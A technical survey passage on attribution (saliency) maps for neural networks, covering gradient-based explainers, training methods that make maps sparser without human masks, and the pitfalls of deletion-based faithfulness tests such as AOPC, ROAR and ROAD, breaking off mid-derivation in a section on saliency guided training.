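# Training neural networks for sparser and more faithful attribution maps without human annotations

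## Attribution maps and training methods that need no human masks

An attribution map scores how much each input of a neural network mattered to one prediction. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the scores can be shown as a heat map over the image. Computer vision researchers usually call this a saliency map. Saliency maps remain a widely used form of explanation in the field, as Lunk, Garreau and Krasnopolsky note in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026).

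Attribution maps are mainly used to diagnose faults in a network. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The high scores in its maps fell on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The repair worked because the maps were roughly faithful to the network. If the maps had wrongly highlighted stethoscopes, they would have been more reassuring, but the fault would have remained.

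Attribution maps from ordinary networks are often too messy to read easily. Several groups have tried to make the maps cleaner by changing how they train the network, without asking people to mark which pixels should matter.

### Three explainers

An explainer is the procedure that computes an attribution map from a model and an input. The simplest one takes the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear score, where the size of each weight is the importance of the corresponding pixel. A model with four inputs is enough to see the idea:

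$$S(x) = 3x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3 - 0.1x_4$$

The model's gradient map is (3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1). Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, while raising $x_4$ by the same amount lowers it by 0.001. So the model depends almost entirely on $x_1$. The map is the same for every input because the model is linear.

Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and its weights are the network's derivatives at that image. One backward pass computes them all. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, which would turn the example's map into (3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). For colour images, they used the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels.

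The gradient can mislead because it describes only how the output changes close to the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a common network component, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, even though only the input could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

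Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input. The baseline stands for the absence of a signal; for images it is often a black picture. The score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

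The gradient measures how sensitive the model is to each input, while integrated gradients measures how much each input contributes relative to a baseline. The two can differ even for the four-input model. With a baseline of zeros, they give the same map for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). For the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the gradient still gives $x_1$ a score of 3, but integrated gradients gives it 0 because $x_1$ equals its baseline value. The drawback is that, with a black baseline, integrated gradients can never highlight a black ball, even when the model recognises it correctly.

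Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th grid of the last convolutional layer, $Z$ the number of cells in it, and $y^c$ the score of class $c$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight for it, then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

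$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result has the resolution of the layer, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then stretches it to the size of the photograph, which is partly why Grad-CAM maps look smooth. The maps also lack pixel-level completeness, as Sarpong and Commey point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), so their scores do not divide up the prediction as integrated gradients does.

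### Noise, and two responses to it

Gradient maps of image classifiers tend to have high scores concentrated roughly around the object, with other bright pixels scattered over the rest of the image in no pattern a person can interpret. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) illustrated this with a photograph of a gazelle and said they could not tell in advance whether the scattered pixels reflected how the network classifies or something more superficial.

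*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) groups explanations of the noise into three competing hypotheses. The first is that the maps are faithful and the network does depend on scattered pixels. The second is that the gradient changes abruptly over tiny distances, because ReLU networks are made of many flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so its value at one point means little. The third is that the output has levelled off with respect to the important inputs, as in the one-input example above, which would explain why informative pixels come out dim.

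Smilkov and colleagues showed directly that gradients can jump. They moved an image a very short way in a random direction, so that the start and end points looked identical and the network classified every image in between correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still swung widely along the way. This weakens the truthful-map hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, because a gradient can be exactly right about an infinitesimal change and still be a poor summary of a visible one.

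In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds on each dataset. On average, networks with a sharper bend had gradient maps with more fine-grained detail. So at least part of the speckle is a real property of the function the network has learned.

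One response is to leave the network alone and smooth the map. SmoothGrad, the method Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes the gradient map $M_c$ for each noisy copy, and averages:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the improvement by eye because they had no ground truth. The procedure would change nothing on the four-input model, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

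However, the smoothed map does not describe the original model exactly. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging the gradients with their signs kept gives the exact gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over noisy inputs. If the user takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any such smoothed model. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the discrepancy between the original model and its smoothed version the "explanation gap", and estimate it from the change in fine-grained detail. For a small convolutional network, SmoothGrad reduced their index of detail from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104.

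The other response is to change the training. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same kind of network with a smoother version of the ReLU, its plain gradient map scored 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad's score on the original network, with a gap of zero. The gap is zero by definition because a plain gradient involves no stand-in, so it is not evidence that the gradient identifies the inputs that matter. The result does show that a network can be trained to have a much smoother gradient of its own. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that adding noise to the training images sharpened the maps, and they suggested penalizing large derivatives directly.

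Changing how the four-input model is trained changes its weights. In the best case for this approach, training would change the score to $3x_1$ alone, and the gradient map would become (3, 0, 0, 0). This map would be cleaner than before and also correct, because the model would have stopped using the other three inputs.

### Training with and without human masks

Attribution maps can be used in training through a regularizer, a term added to the loss to encourage some property besides correct prediction. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses masks in which people mark the inputs that should be irrelevant to each example, and penalizes large gradients with respect to those inputs.

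Human masks are expensive, and most datasets have only ordinary labels. Masks also reflect human opinion about what should matter. That helps steer a model away from a known shortcut but reveals little about what the model currently does. Annotation-free methods use only the ordinary training labels. The simplest is a limiting case of Ross and colleagues' method in which every input is marked as irrelevant, so the penalty shrinks all input gradients.

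More selective annotation-free methods fall into three families.

- Masking methods hide the inputs that the model's own map ranks lowest and train the model to give the same output without them, as in the saliency guided training of Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*.
- Consistency methods train the model so that the map of a flipped or cropped image matches the flipped or cropped map of the original, which *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (2021) does with Grad-CAM.
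- Sparsity penalties reward the model for concentrating its attributions on few inputs, a quality that researchers often measure with the Gini index, which is 0 when all attributions are equal and near 1 when a few inputs hold nearly everything.

All three take their training signal from the model's own maps, so if those maps are poor to begin with, training may improve the wrong thing. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of consistency methods that use Grad-CAM, arguing that two maps can agree while the evidence behind the two predictions differs.

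### Clean maps and faithful maps

A clean map has few high scores, concentrated in one place or on a small set of inputs, and it changes little when the input changes slightly. In a faithful map, the high-scored inputs are the ones the model relies on. Measuring cleanness requires only the scores, specifically how they are spread within one map and how much they change when the input is slightly altered, whereas faithfulness depends on how the map relates to the model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) therefore lists sparsity, stability and faithfulness as separate aims.

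An attribution map can be faithful or clean without being both. Suppose a model computes the score $0.9x_1 + x_2 + 0.8x_3 + 0.9x_4$, and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the score is 3.6. The gradient map (0.9, 1, 0.8, 0.9) is perfectly faithful but about as far from clean as a map can be. A procedure that always returns (0, 1, 0, 0) for this model produces a map that is as sparse as possible and completely stable. But that map is unfaithful, because it assigns zero attribution to $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ even though setting them to zero would remove 2.6 of the 3.6 points.

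Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a closely related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a text classifier with a heat map that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, yet no map would contain any information about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. In a study with 65 participants, Bhusal and colleagues found that viewers considered the cleaner maps from their smoothed training method more trustworthy, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

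Measuring faithfulness is harder, because nobody can directly observe what a network relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image, recorded how the class score changed, and compared the result with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation over 2,510 images was 0.254, which was higher than for the other explainers they tested but still weak. Deletion tests similarly remove inputs in the order a map ranks them and record how far the prediction falls. These tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

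Training can clean a map in more than one way. It can make the model depend on fewer inputs, as in the move to $3x_1$, and then the cleaner map is accurate. It can also flatten the output near the training images, which cleans the map even though larger changes to the same inputs still affect the output. In the one-input example, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a gradient penalty would be zero there, but the output still depends on $x$.

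There is already some evidence that attribution maps can look better without becoming more faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) applied consistency training to a classifier of brain tumours in MRI scans. More of the map's total score then fell inside the tumour, and results improved on a test that restores pixels in ranked order, but the deletion score got worse. For each annotation-free method, the question is therefore whether training makes the maps more faithful or only better-looking.

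## Deletion tests and the trouble with comparing two models

A deletion test is the usual way to check whether an attribution map is faithful. If the map is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the prediction a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should barely change it.

### How a deletion test works

The tester ranks the inputs of one example by their scores in the map, replaces the first few with something uninformative, such as grey pixels, and runs the model on the altered example. The tester repeats this with a few more inputs each time until a chosen share is missing, then plots the model's confidence in its original prediction against the share removed. If the tester removes the most relevant inputs first, a faithful map gives a curve that drops steeply at the start. If the tester removes the least relevant first, the curve should stay flat until late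 in the test.

The earlier four-input model $S(x) = 3x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3 - 0.1x_4$ gives a score of 3.2 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). If removing an input means setting it to zero, removing inputs from the top of the gradient map downwards takes the score to 0.2, 0, −0.1 and then 0. Removing them from the bottom upwards takes it to 3.3, 3.2, 3.0 and then 0.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, condensed the most-relevant-first curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals and $f$ is the model's score for the predicted class, then

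$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A higher AOPC is better. In the four-input example it is 2.54. The same formula gives 0.66 for the least-relevant-first curve, where a low number is the good result.

Samek and colleagues removed squares of 9 by 9 pixels from photographs, filled each with random values, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture. They compared this with removing squares in random order. For one scene classifier, input-gradient maps started out clearly better than random order on pictures from the collection used to train the classifier, but were worse than random on pictures from another collection. They attribute this to gradients being a poor guide in regions of the input space where training never shaped the function properly. So even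 for one model and one explainer, the score depends on the test pictures.

Two other popular scores come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, which also introduced an explainer of that name. The deletion score is the area under the most-relevant-first curve, so lower is better. The insertion score runs the process in reverse: it starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the top-ranked pixels first, and takes the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. Writing $x_{-u}$ for the image without its top-ranked fraction $u$, and $\tilde{x}_{+u}$ for the blurred image with that fraction restored,

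$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-u})\,du, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f(\tilde{x}_{+u})\,du$$

When removal continues until nothing is left, AOPC is roughly the starting confidence minus the deletion score.

The two RISE scores, deletion and insertion, favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, because an early fall in the model's output improves the score most. Insertion favours more spread-out maps, because they bring back useful secondary information sooner. Reporting only the deletion score therefore favours a model trained to have sparser maps.

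For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, use a pair of scores. Let $r$ be the words an explanation selects, called the rationale, and let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted class $j$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the rationale goes, so high is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale stays, so low is good, despite the name. They are single points on the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also average over several, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn:

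$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \big( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of cut-offs (five in this case), $r_k$ contains the words up to the $k$-th cut-off, and $r_0$ is empty. The sufficiency version has the same form.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree even when both are measured correctly. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb", "brilliant" and "moving". A classifier's confidence that the review is positive is 0.4 without any of them. It gains 0.3 if at least one of "superb" and "brilliant" is present, and 0.2 if "moving" is present, so the full review gets 0.9. The rationale "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0, because "brilliant" still supplies the same evidence, and a sufficiency of 0.2. The rationale "moving" has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.3. Higher comprehensiveness and lower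 sufficiency are better, so the two scores rank these rationales in opposite orders.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures, these two and infidelity. They argue that the requirement to be "faithful" is incompletely specified, so testers have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

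Unlike deletion tests, infidelity uses the sizes of the attribution scores. It randomly perturbs the input and compares the change in the model's output that the attributions predict with the change that actually occurs. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) divides ten faithfulness measures by whether they use the sizes of the scores or only their order, and places deletion, insertion and AOPC in the order-only group. Measures in that group can miss changes in sparsity. For example, squaring every score in a map of positive numbers makes the map more concentrated but preserves the ranking, so every deletion score stays the same.

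### When the holes are strange

A prediction can fall in a deletion test because the evidence was removed or because the model has never seen a photograph with grey holes in it. Such a photograph is off-distribution, so training did not determine how the model should respond to it. Holes can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often make up for small blurred regions from their surroundings.

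Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled images, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network of the same kind, trained on pictures with the same proportion of pixels replaced, reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there. A collapse in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the removed pixels mattered, though this result doesn't prove that the original classifier had been using the pixels that remained.

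Hooker and colleagues built their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), on that comparison. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. A better map should make accuracy fall further. On artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, they tried the worst possible ranking, which puts the informative inputs last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early and the ranking looked good, but with retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

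On real photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients or integrated gradients lowered the retrained network's accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image and one that takes the variance of the gradients, did far better than random.

Retraining creates a new problem, however, because the network being tested is no longer the one the map describes. If every picture carries its label in two corners and the original model reads only the left one, a faithful map marks the left corner. ROAR removes that corner, but the new network learns to read the right one, so accuracy holds up and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and suggest testing at many levels of removal, since accuracy should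 drop sharply once every copy is gone. That helps only if the map also ranks the second copy fairly high, and a faithful map of this model would not necessarily do so. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general distinction that AOPC measures a particular model, while ROAR is more informative about which features matter in the dataset.

The difficulty is greater for models trained to use fewer inputs. Hooker and colleagues warn that ROAR can fail for a model with built-in feature selection, because the retrained model may start using inputs that the original ignored. They advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining, which is easy for a linear model with some weights at zero. But in a deep network, the ignored pixels can differ from image to image, and the tester may have no way to identify them except the attribution map being tested.

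Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. The shape of the removed region can reveal the image's class. If a map highlights an object on the left in one class of picture and on the right in another, a retrained network can infer the class from the position of the grey patch. They trained a network on the removal masks alone, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With masks from the attribution method that revealed the most, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

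Their method, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to detect instead of retraining the model. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. It then solves for all the missing pixels together and adds a little noise. With a fixed fill colour, the rankings of eight explainers under most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first removal had a rank correlation of about zero, with or without retraining. With the new fill, the correlation rose to about 0.6. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 in one removal order and 0.94 in the other. Evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

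Agreement between two versions of a test doesn't show that either measures the right thing, though. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. The blurring used only the map, so it could not add any information about the model. Yet the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. The reason seems to be that the scores depend on the shape of the removed region. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels, scattered over the picture, still reached 71% accuracy, but they reached only 28% when the missing pixels formed a single random rectangle of the same area. When the missing pixels are scattered, the pixels left beside them carry nearly the same information. A training method that makes maps smoother or more compact could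 therefore raise ROAR and ROAD scores even if the maps are no more faithful than before.

Another option is to train the model on inputs with pieces missing, so that deletion no longer produces inputs unlike those it was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) proposed this for text classifiers, training them on randomly masked copies alongside the originals. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) applies the idea to language models already trained to predict hidden words. During fine-tuning, half of the examples have a random share of their words hidden, anywhere from none to all. A tester can then delete words from the finished model's inputs without retraining it.

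*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an existing model on random masks that do not depend on any explainer, which avoids the leak that Rong and colleagues found. At test time it also removes inputs partly at random, so the altered examples stay close to what the model saw in fine-tuning. This addresses a weakness of the simpler versions, in which a model that has learned to handle scattered missing pixels may still handle one solid missing block poorly.

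Fine-tuning with masked inputs changes the model, so the test shows what the fine-tuned network relies on, not what the original did. The fine-tuned network may rely on more inputs, since random masking penalizes dependence on any single one. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by masking during the original training, but then the tester cannot use the method on a network that somebody else has already trained.

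### Comparing maps from two models

Researchers designed nearly all deletion tests to compare explainers on a single model. If deleting parts of an input makes it unlike the model's training data, this affects every explainer being compared, though not always to the same degree. A training method changes the model itself, so evaluating it means comparing maps from two different models, which may respond quite differently to deletions in general.

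Deletion tests can mislead when they are used to compare two models. In an invented example, models A and B both classify an image correctly with a confidence of 0.90. A tester removes a quarter of the pixels, first the top-ranked quarter and then a random one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the intact image | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top-ranked quarter removed | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Random quarter removed | 0.35 | 0.80 |
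| Fall for the map's ranking | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Margin over random removal | 0.05 | 0.35 |

B's map beats random removal by a much wider margin than A's does, although A's map has the better raw score. Removing the pixels that each map ranks highest causes a drop of 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B. But removing almost any quarter of the pixels ruins A's prediction, and using its map to choose them adds only 0.05 to the drop. B tolerates random removal well, and its map finds the pixels whose loss does real harm.

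B could be a version of A that was also trained on masked images, since masking methods such as saliency guided training can produce this kind of difference. Someone who reported only the fall under most-relevant-first deletion would conclude that the training had damaged the maps. Least-relevant-first deletion has the opposite bias and favours B, because removing low-ranked inputs is similar to the masking used in B's training.

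Raw scores also depend on how confident a model is. Suppose A is a two-class model and someone doubles the weights and bias of its final layer. Its decisions and pixel rankings stay the same, but its confidence on the intact image rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and its confidence after the top-ranked quarter of pixels is deleted falls from 0.30 to 0.16. The raw drop caused by deletion therefore grows from 0.60 to 0.83. Regularizers often change a model's confidence, so they can change the score without changing how the map ranks pixels.

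Published results contain the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues tested four explainers on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and the less accurate VGG16. With their own explainer, ResNet50 had a better insertion score than VGG16 (0.727 versus 0.666, where higher is better) but a worse deletion score (0.108 versus 0.098, where lower is better). The same reversal occurs for the other three explainers. A plausible cause is that ResNet50 is more confident throughout, which raises the area under both curves and therefore both scores.

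The text results of DeYoung and colleagues show why sufficiency scores need a random baseline. On film reviews, gradient-based rationales had an average sufficiency of 0.112, while random words scored worse, at 0.330. On a fact-checking dataset, rationales from another explainer, based on the network's attention weights, scored 0.122, and so did random words. The two explainers' raw scores are nearly equal, but only the first did better than chance. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random words because the scores depend on the underlying model.

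Accuracy is another confounder. Samek and colleagues followed a CIFAR-10 network through training and found that AOPC rose along with its accuracy. They saw this as a possible way to judge a network without labels. But it also means that a difference in AOPC between two training methods may partly reflect how well each network learned the task.

ROAR avoids some of this because it can evaluate the masks from both models with freshly trained networks of the same kind, so any fragility in A or B doesn't affect the scores. But the scores then compare only how well each set of masks finds informative pixels in the dataset, and a map could do well at that without describing its own model. A later section discusses DiffROAR, a variant that builds on ROAR's advantage.

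### What the margin over random removal leaves out

Subtracting the random baseline is a large improvement, but it still doesn't make two models' scores comparable. The two linear models from the previous section show why. $S(x)$ depends mostly on $x_1$, while $0.9x_1 + x_2 + 0.8x_3 + 0.9x_4$ depends on all four inputs about equally. At $x = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, removing the top-ranked input lowers the first model's score by 94% and the second's by 28%. Removing a random input lowers each score by 25% on average. The margins are therefore 69 and 3 percentage points, even though both models' gradient maps are perfectly faithful.

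So the margin partly measures how concentrated the model's reliance on pixels is. If a sparsity penalty makes a network depend on fewer pixels, its margin should grow even when the old map described the old network as well as the new map describes the new one. The larger margin isn't evidence that the explanation has become more faithful, though the change in the network may be welcome.

The margin also depends heavily on how the tester removes inputs. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed this on breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They tested seven explainers on one network that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network is a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches and combines information across them through attention. They removed patches by painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the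 scan, or blocking them inside the attention mechanism. A blocked patch takes no part in the computation, so no replacement pixels can affect the output. The table gives deletion scores for random removal and for the two best explainers that target a particular class. Lower scores are better.

| Way of removing patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
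| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The explainers' scores barely change from row to row, but the random baseline changes a lot. Grad-CAM's margin over random order is 0.008 with black patches, where the confidence intervals overlap, and 0.176 with attention masking, even though the network and the maps are the same in every row. If two networks differed in how robust they were to black patches, a tester who used only black patches could find a difference this large and wrongly conclude that the maps caused it.

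Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of explainers changes with the method of removal. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the ranking, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places but their confidence intervals always overlap. The study was also small, with 116 test scans, and its classifier was right only 57% of the time. But the explainers' distance from random order changes by much more than the uncertainty.

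Poolpol and colleagues also warn that the deletion score depends on whether a map explains one class or several. Grad-CAM normally explains the score of one class. When they averaged its maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, near the random baseline of 0.512. A comparison between two training methods would therefore be unfair if one method's maps explained the predicted class and the other's pooled all the classes.

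The choice of random baseline also affects the comparison. Random removal usually means removing scattered pixels, which Song and colleagues' experiments with rectangles show is unusually harmless. If training turns a speckled map into a compact one, the margin over this baseline can grow merely because the removed pixels are now next to each other. A fairer baseline would remove regions of the same size and shape from random places in the image.

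In principle, a ceiling for each model would deal with the problem of concentration. The tester would find the set of inputs whose removal does the most damage, and then report how far the map gets from random removal towards that limit:

$$\frac{\text{fall}_{\text{map}} - \text{fall}_{\text{random}}}{\text{fall}_{\text{best}} - \text{fall}_{\text{random}}}$$

Both linear models would score 1, as they should. For a deep network, brute force can't find the best set, because there are more than $10^{46}$ ways to remove a quarter of the patches from an image cut into just 196. Hase and colleagues use heuristic search to find good sets of words, and a similar search could give an approximate ceiling for images. But unless the model has been trained on images with missing patches, the search is likely to find holes that confuse the model rather than remove its evidence.

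## Training a model to ignore its low-ranked inputs

Saliency guided training builds the least-relevant-first deletion test into training. For each example $X$ with label $y$, Ismail and colleagues do the following.

1. Compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to every input.
2. Sort the inputs by gradient and replace the lowest $k$ with uninformative values, which gives a masked copy $\tilde{X}$.
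3. Run the model on both $X$ and $\tilde{X}$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of the ordinary classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ and a penalty for any difference between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(X)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{X})\big), \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the intact image and 0.8 and 0.2 on the masked one, the divergence is 0.04. If the probabilities on the masked image are instead 0.5 each, it is 0.37. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence matters relative to correct prediction.

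The model's gradients change along with its weights, so the method ranks the inputs again for each batch. The ranking only selects which inputs to replace, and the optimizer doesn't differentiate through the sorting. The method therefore avoids computing the second derivatives that a direct penalty on input gradients requires.

### What to mask and what to put in its place

For images, Ismail and colleagues mask half of the values by replacing each with a random number from the range of its colour channel. In a 28-by-28-pixel image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this replaces 392 of the 784 pixels.

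Words have no such range, so the supplement to the paper lists five rules for text: delete the low-ranked words, or replace each with an unknown-word marker, a separator, a random word, or the closest high-ranked word before it. If "dull", "superb" and "acting" rank highest in "dull plot but superb acting", the last rule turns the phrase into "dull dull dull superb acting". Ismail and colleagues chose this rule because it gave the best results on their three text datasets, so the scores they report on those datasets may make the method look somewhat better than it is. They masked 60 to 80% of the words.

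The best share of inputs to mask, $k$, is hard to know in advance. For time series, the values of $k$ in the supplement range from 2% to 90% and are set separately for each combination of dataset and network, while $\lambda$ is always 1. Ordinary training has no $k$ to tune, so part of any gain may come from choosing it well.

The paper and its supplement also leave it unclear whether the "lowest" gradients are those closest to zero or the most negative ones. The paper's formula sorts gradients in ascending order and masks from the bottom, which taken literally removes the most negative first. But one caption describes gradients near zero as the uninformative ones, which implies sorting by absolute value.

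Sorting inputs by signed value rather than absolute value can make a large difference. If a model computes $3x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3 - 2x_4$, sorting by absolute value masks $x_3$ first, which has little effect on the output. Sorting by signed value first masks $x_4$, the second most influential input, and trains the model to disregard evidence against its prediction. For images, the signed order would also depend on whether the digits are white on black or black on white, because inverting the colours flips the sign of every gradient.

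Later implementers have mostly used absolute values. *Does Saliency-Based Training bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?* (Karkehabadi, 2023) describes the method as sorting by magnitude. *SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) and *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) define their own variants with absolute gradients.

### A penalty on gradients that are already small

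A first-order expansion shows what the KL term does to the model. Let $B$ be the set of masked inputs and $\delta_i$ the amount by which masking changes input $i$. If the changes are small, the probability $p_c$ of class $c$ shifts by about

$$\Delta p_c \approx \sum_{i \in B} \delta_i \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For two sets of probabilities that are close together, the KL divergence is about half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by $p_c$. Substituting the shift gives

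$$D_{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{1}{p_c}\Big(\sum_{i\in B} \delta_i \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2$$

If the changes are independent and average to zero, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the cross terms cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in B} \sigma_i^2 \sum_c \frac{1}{p_c}\Big(\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2$$

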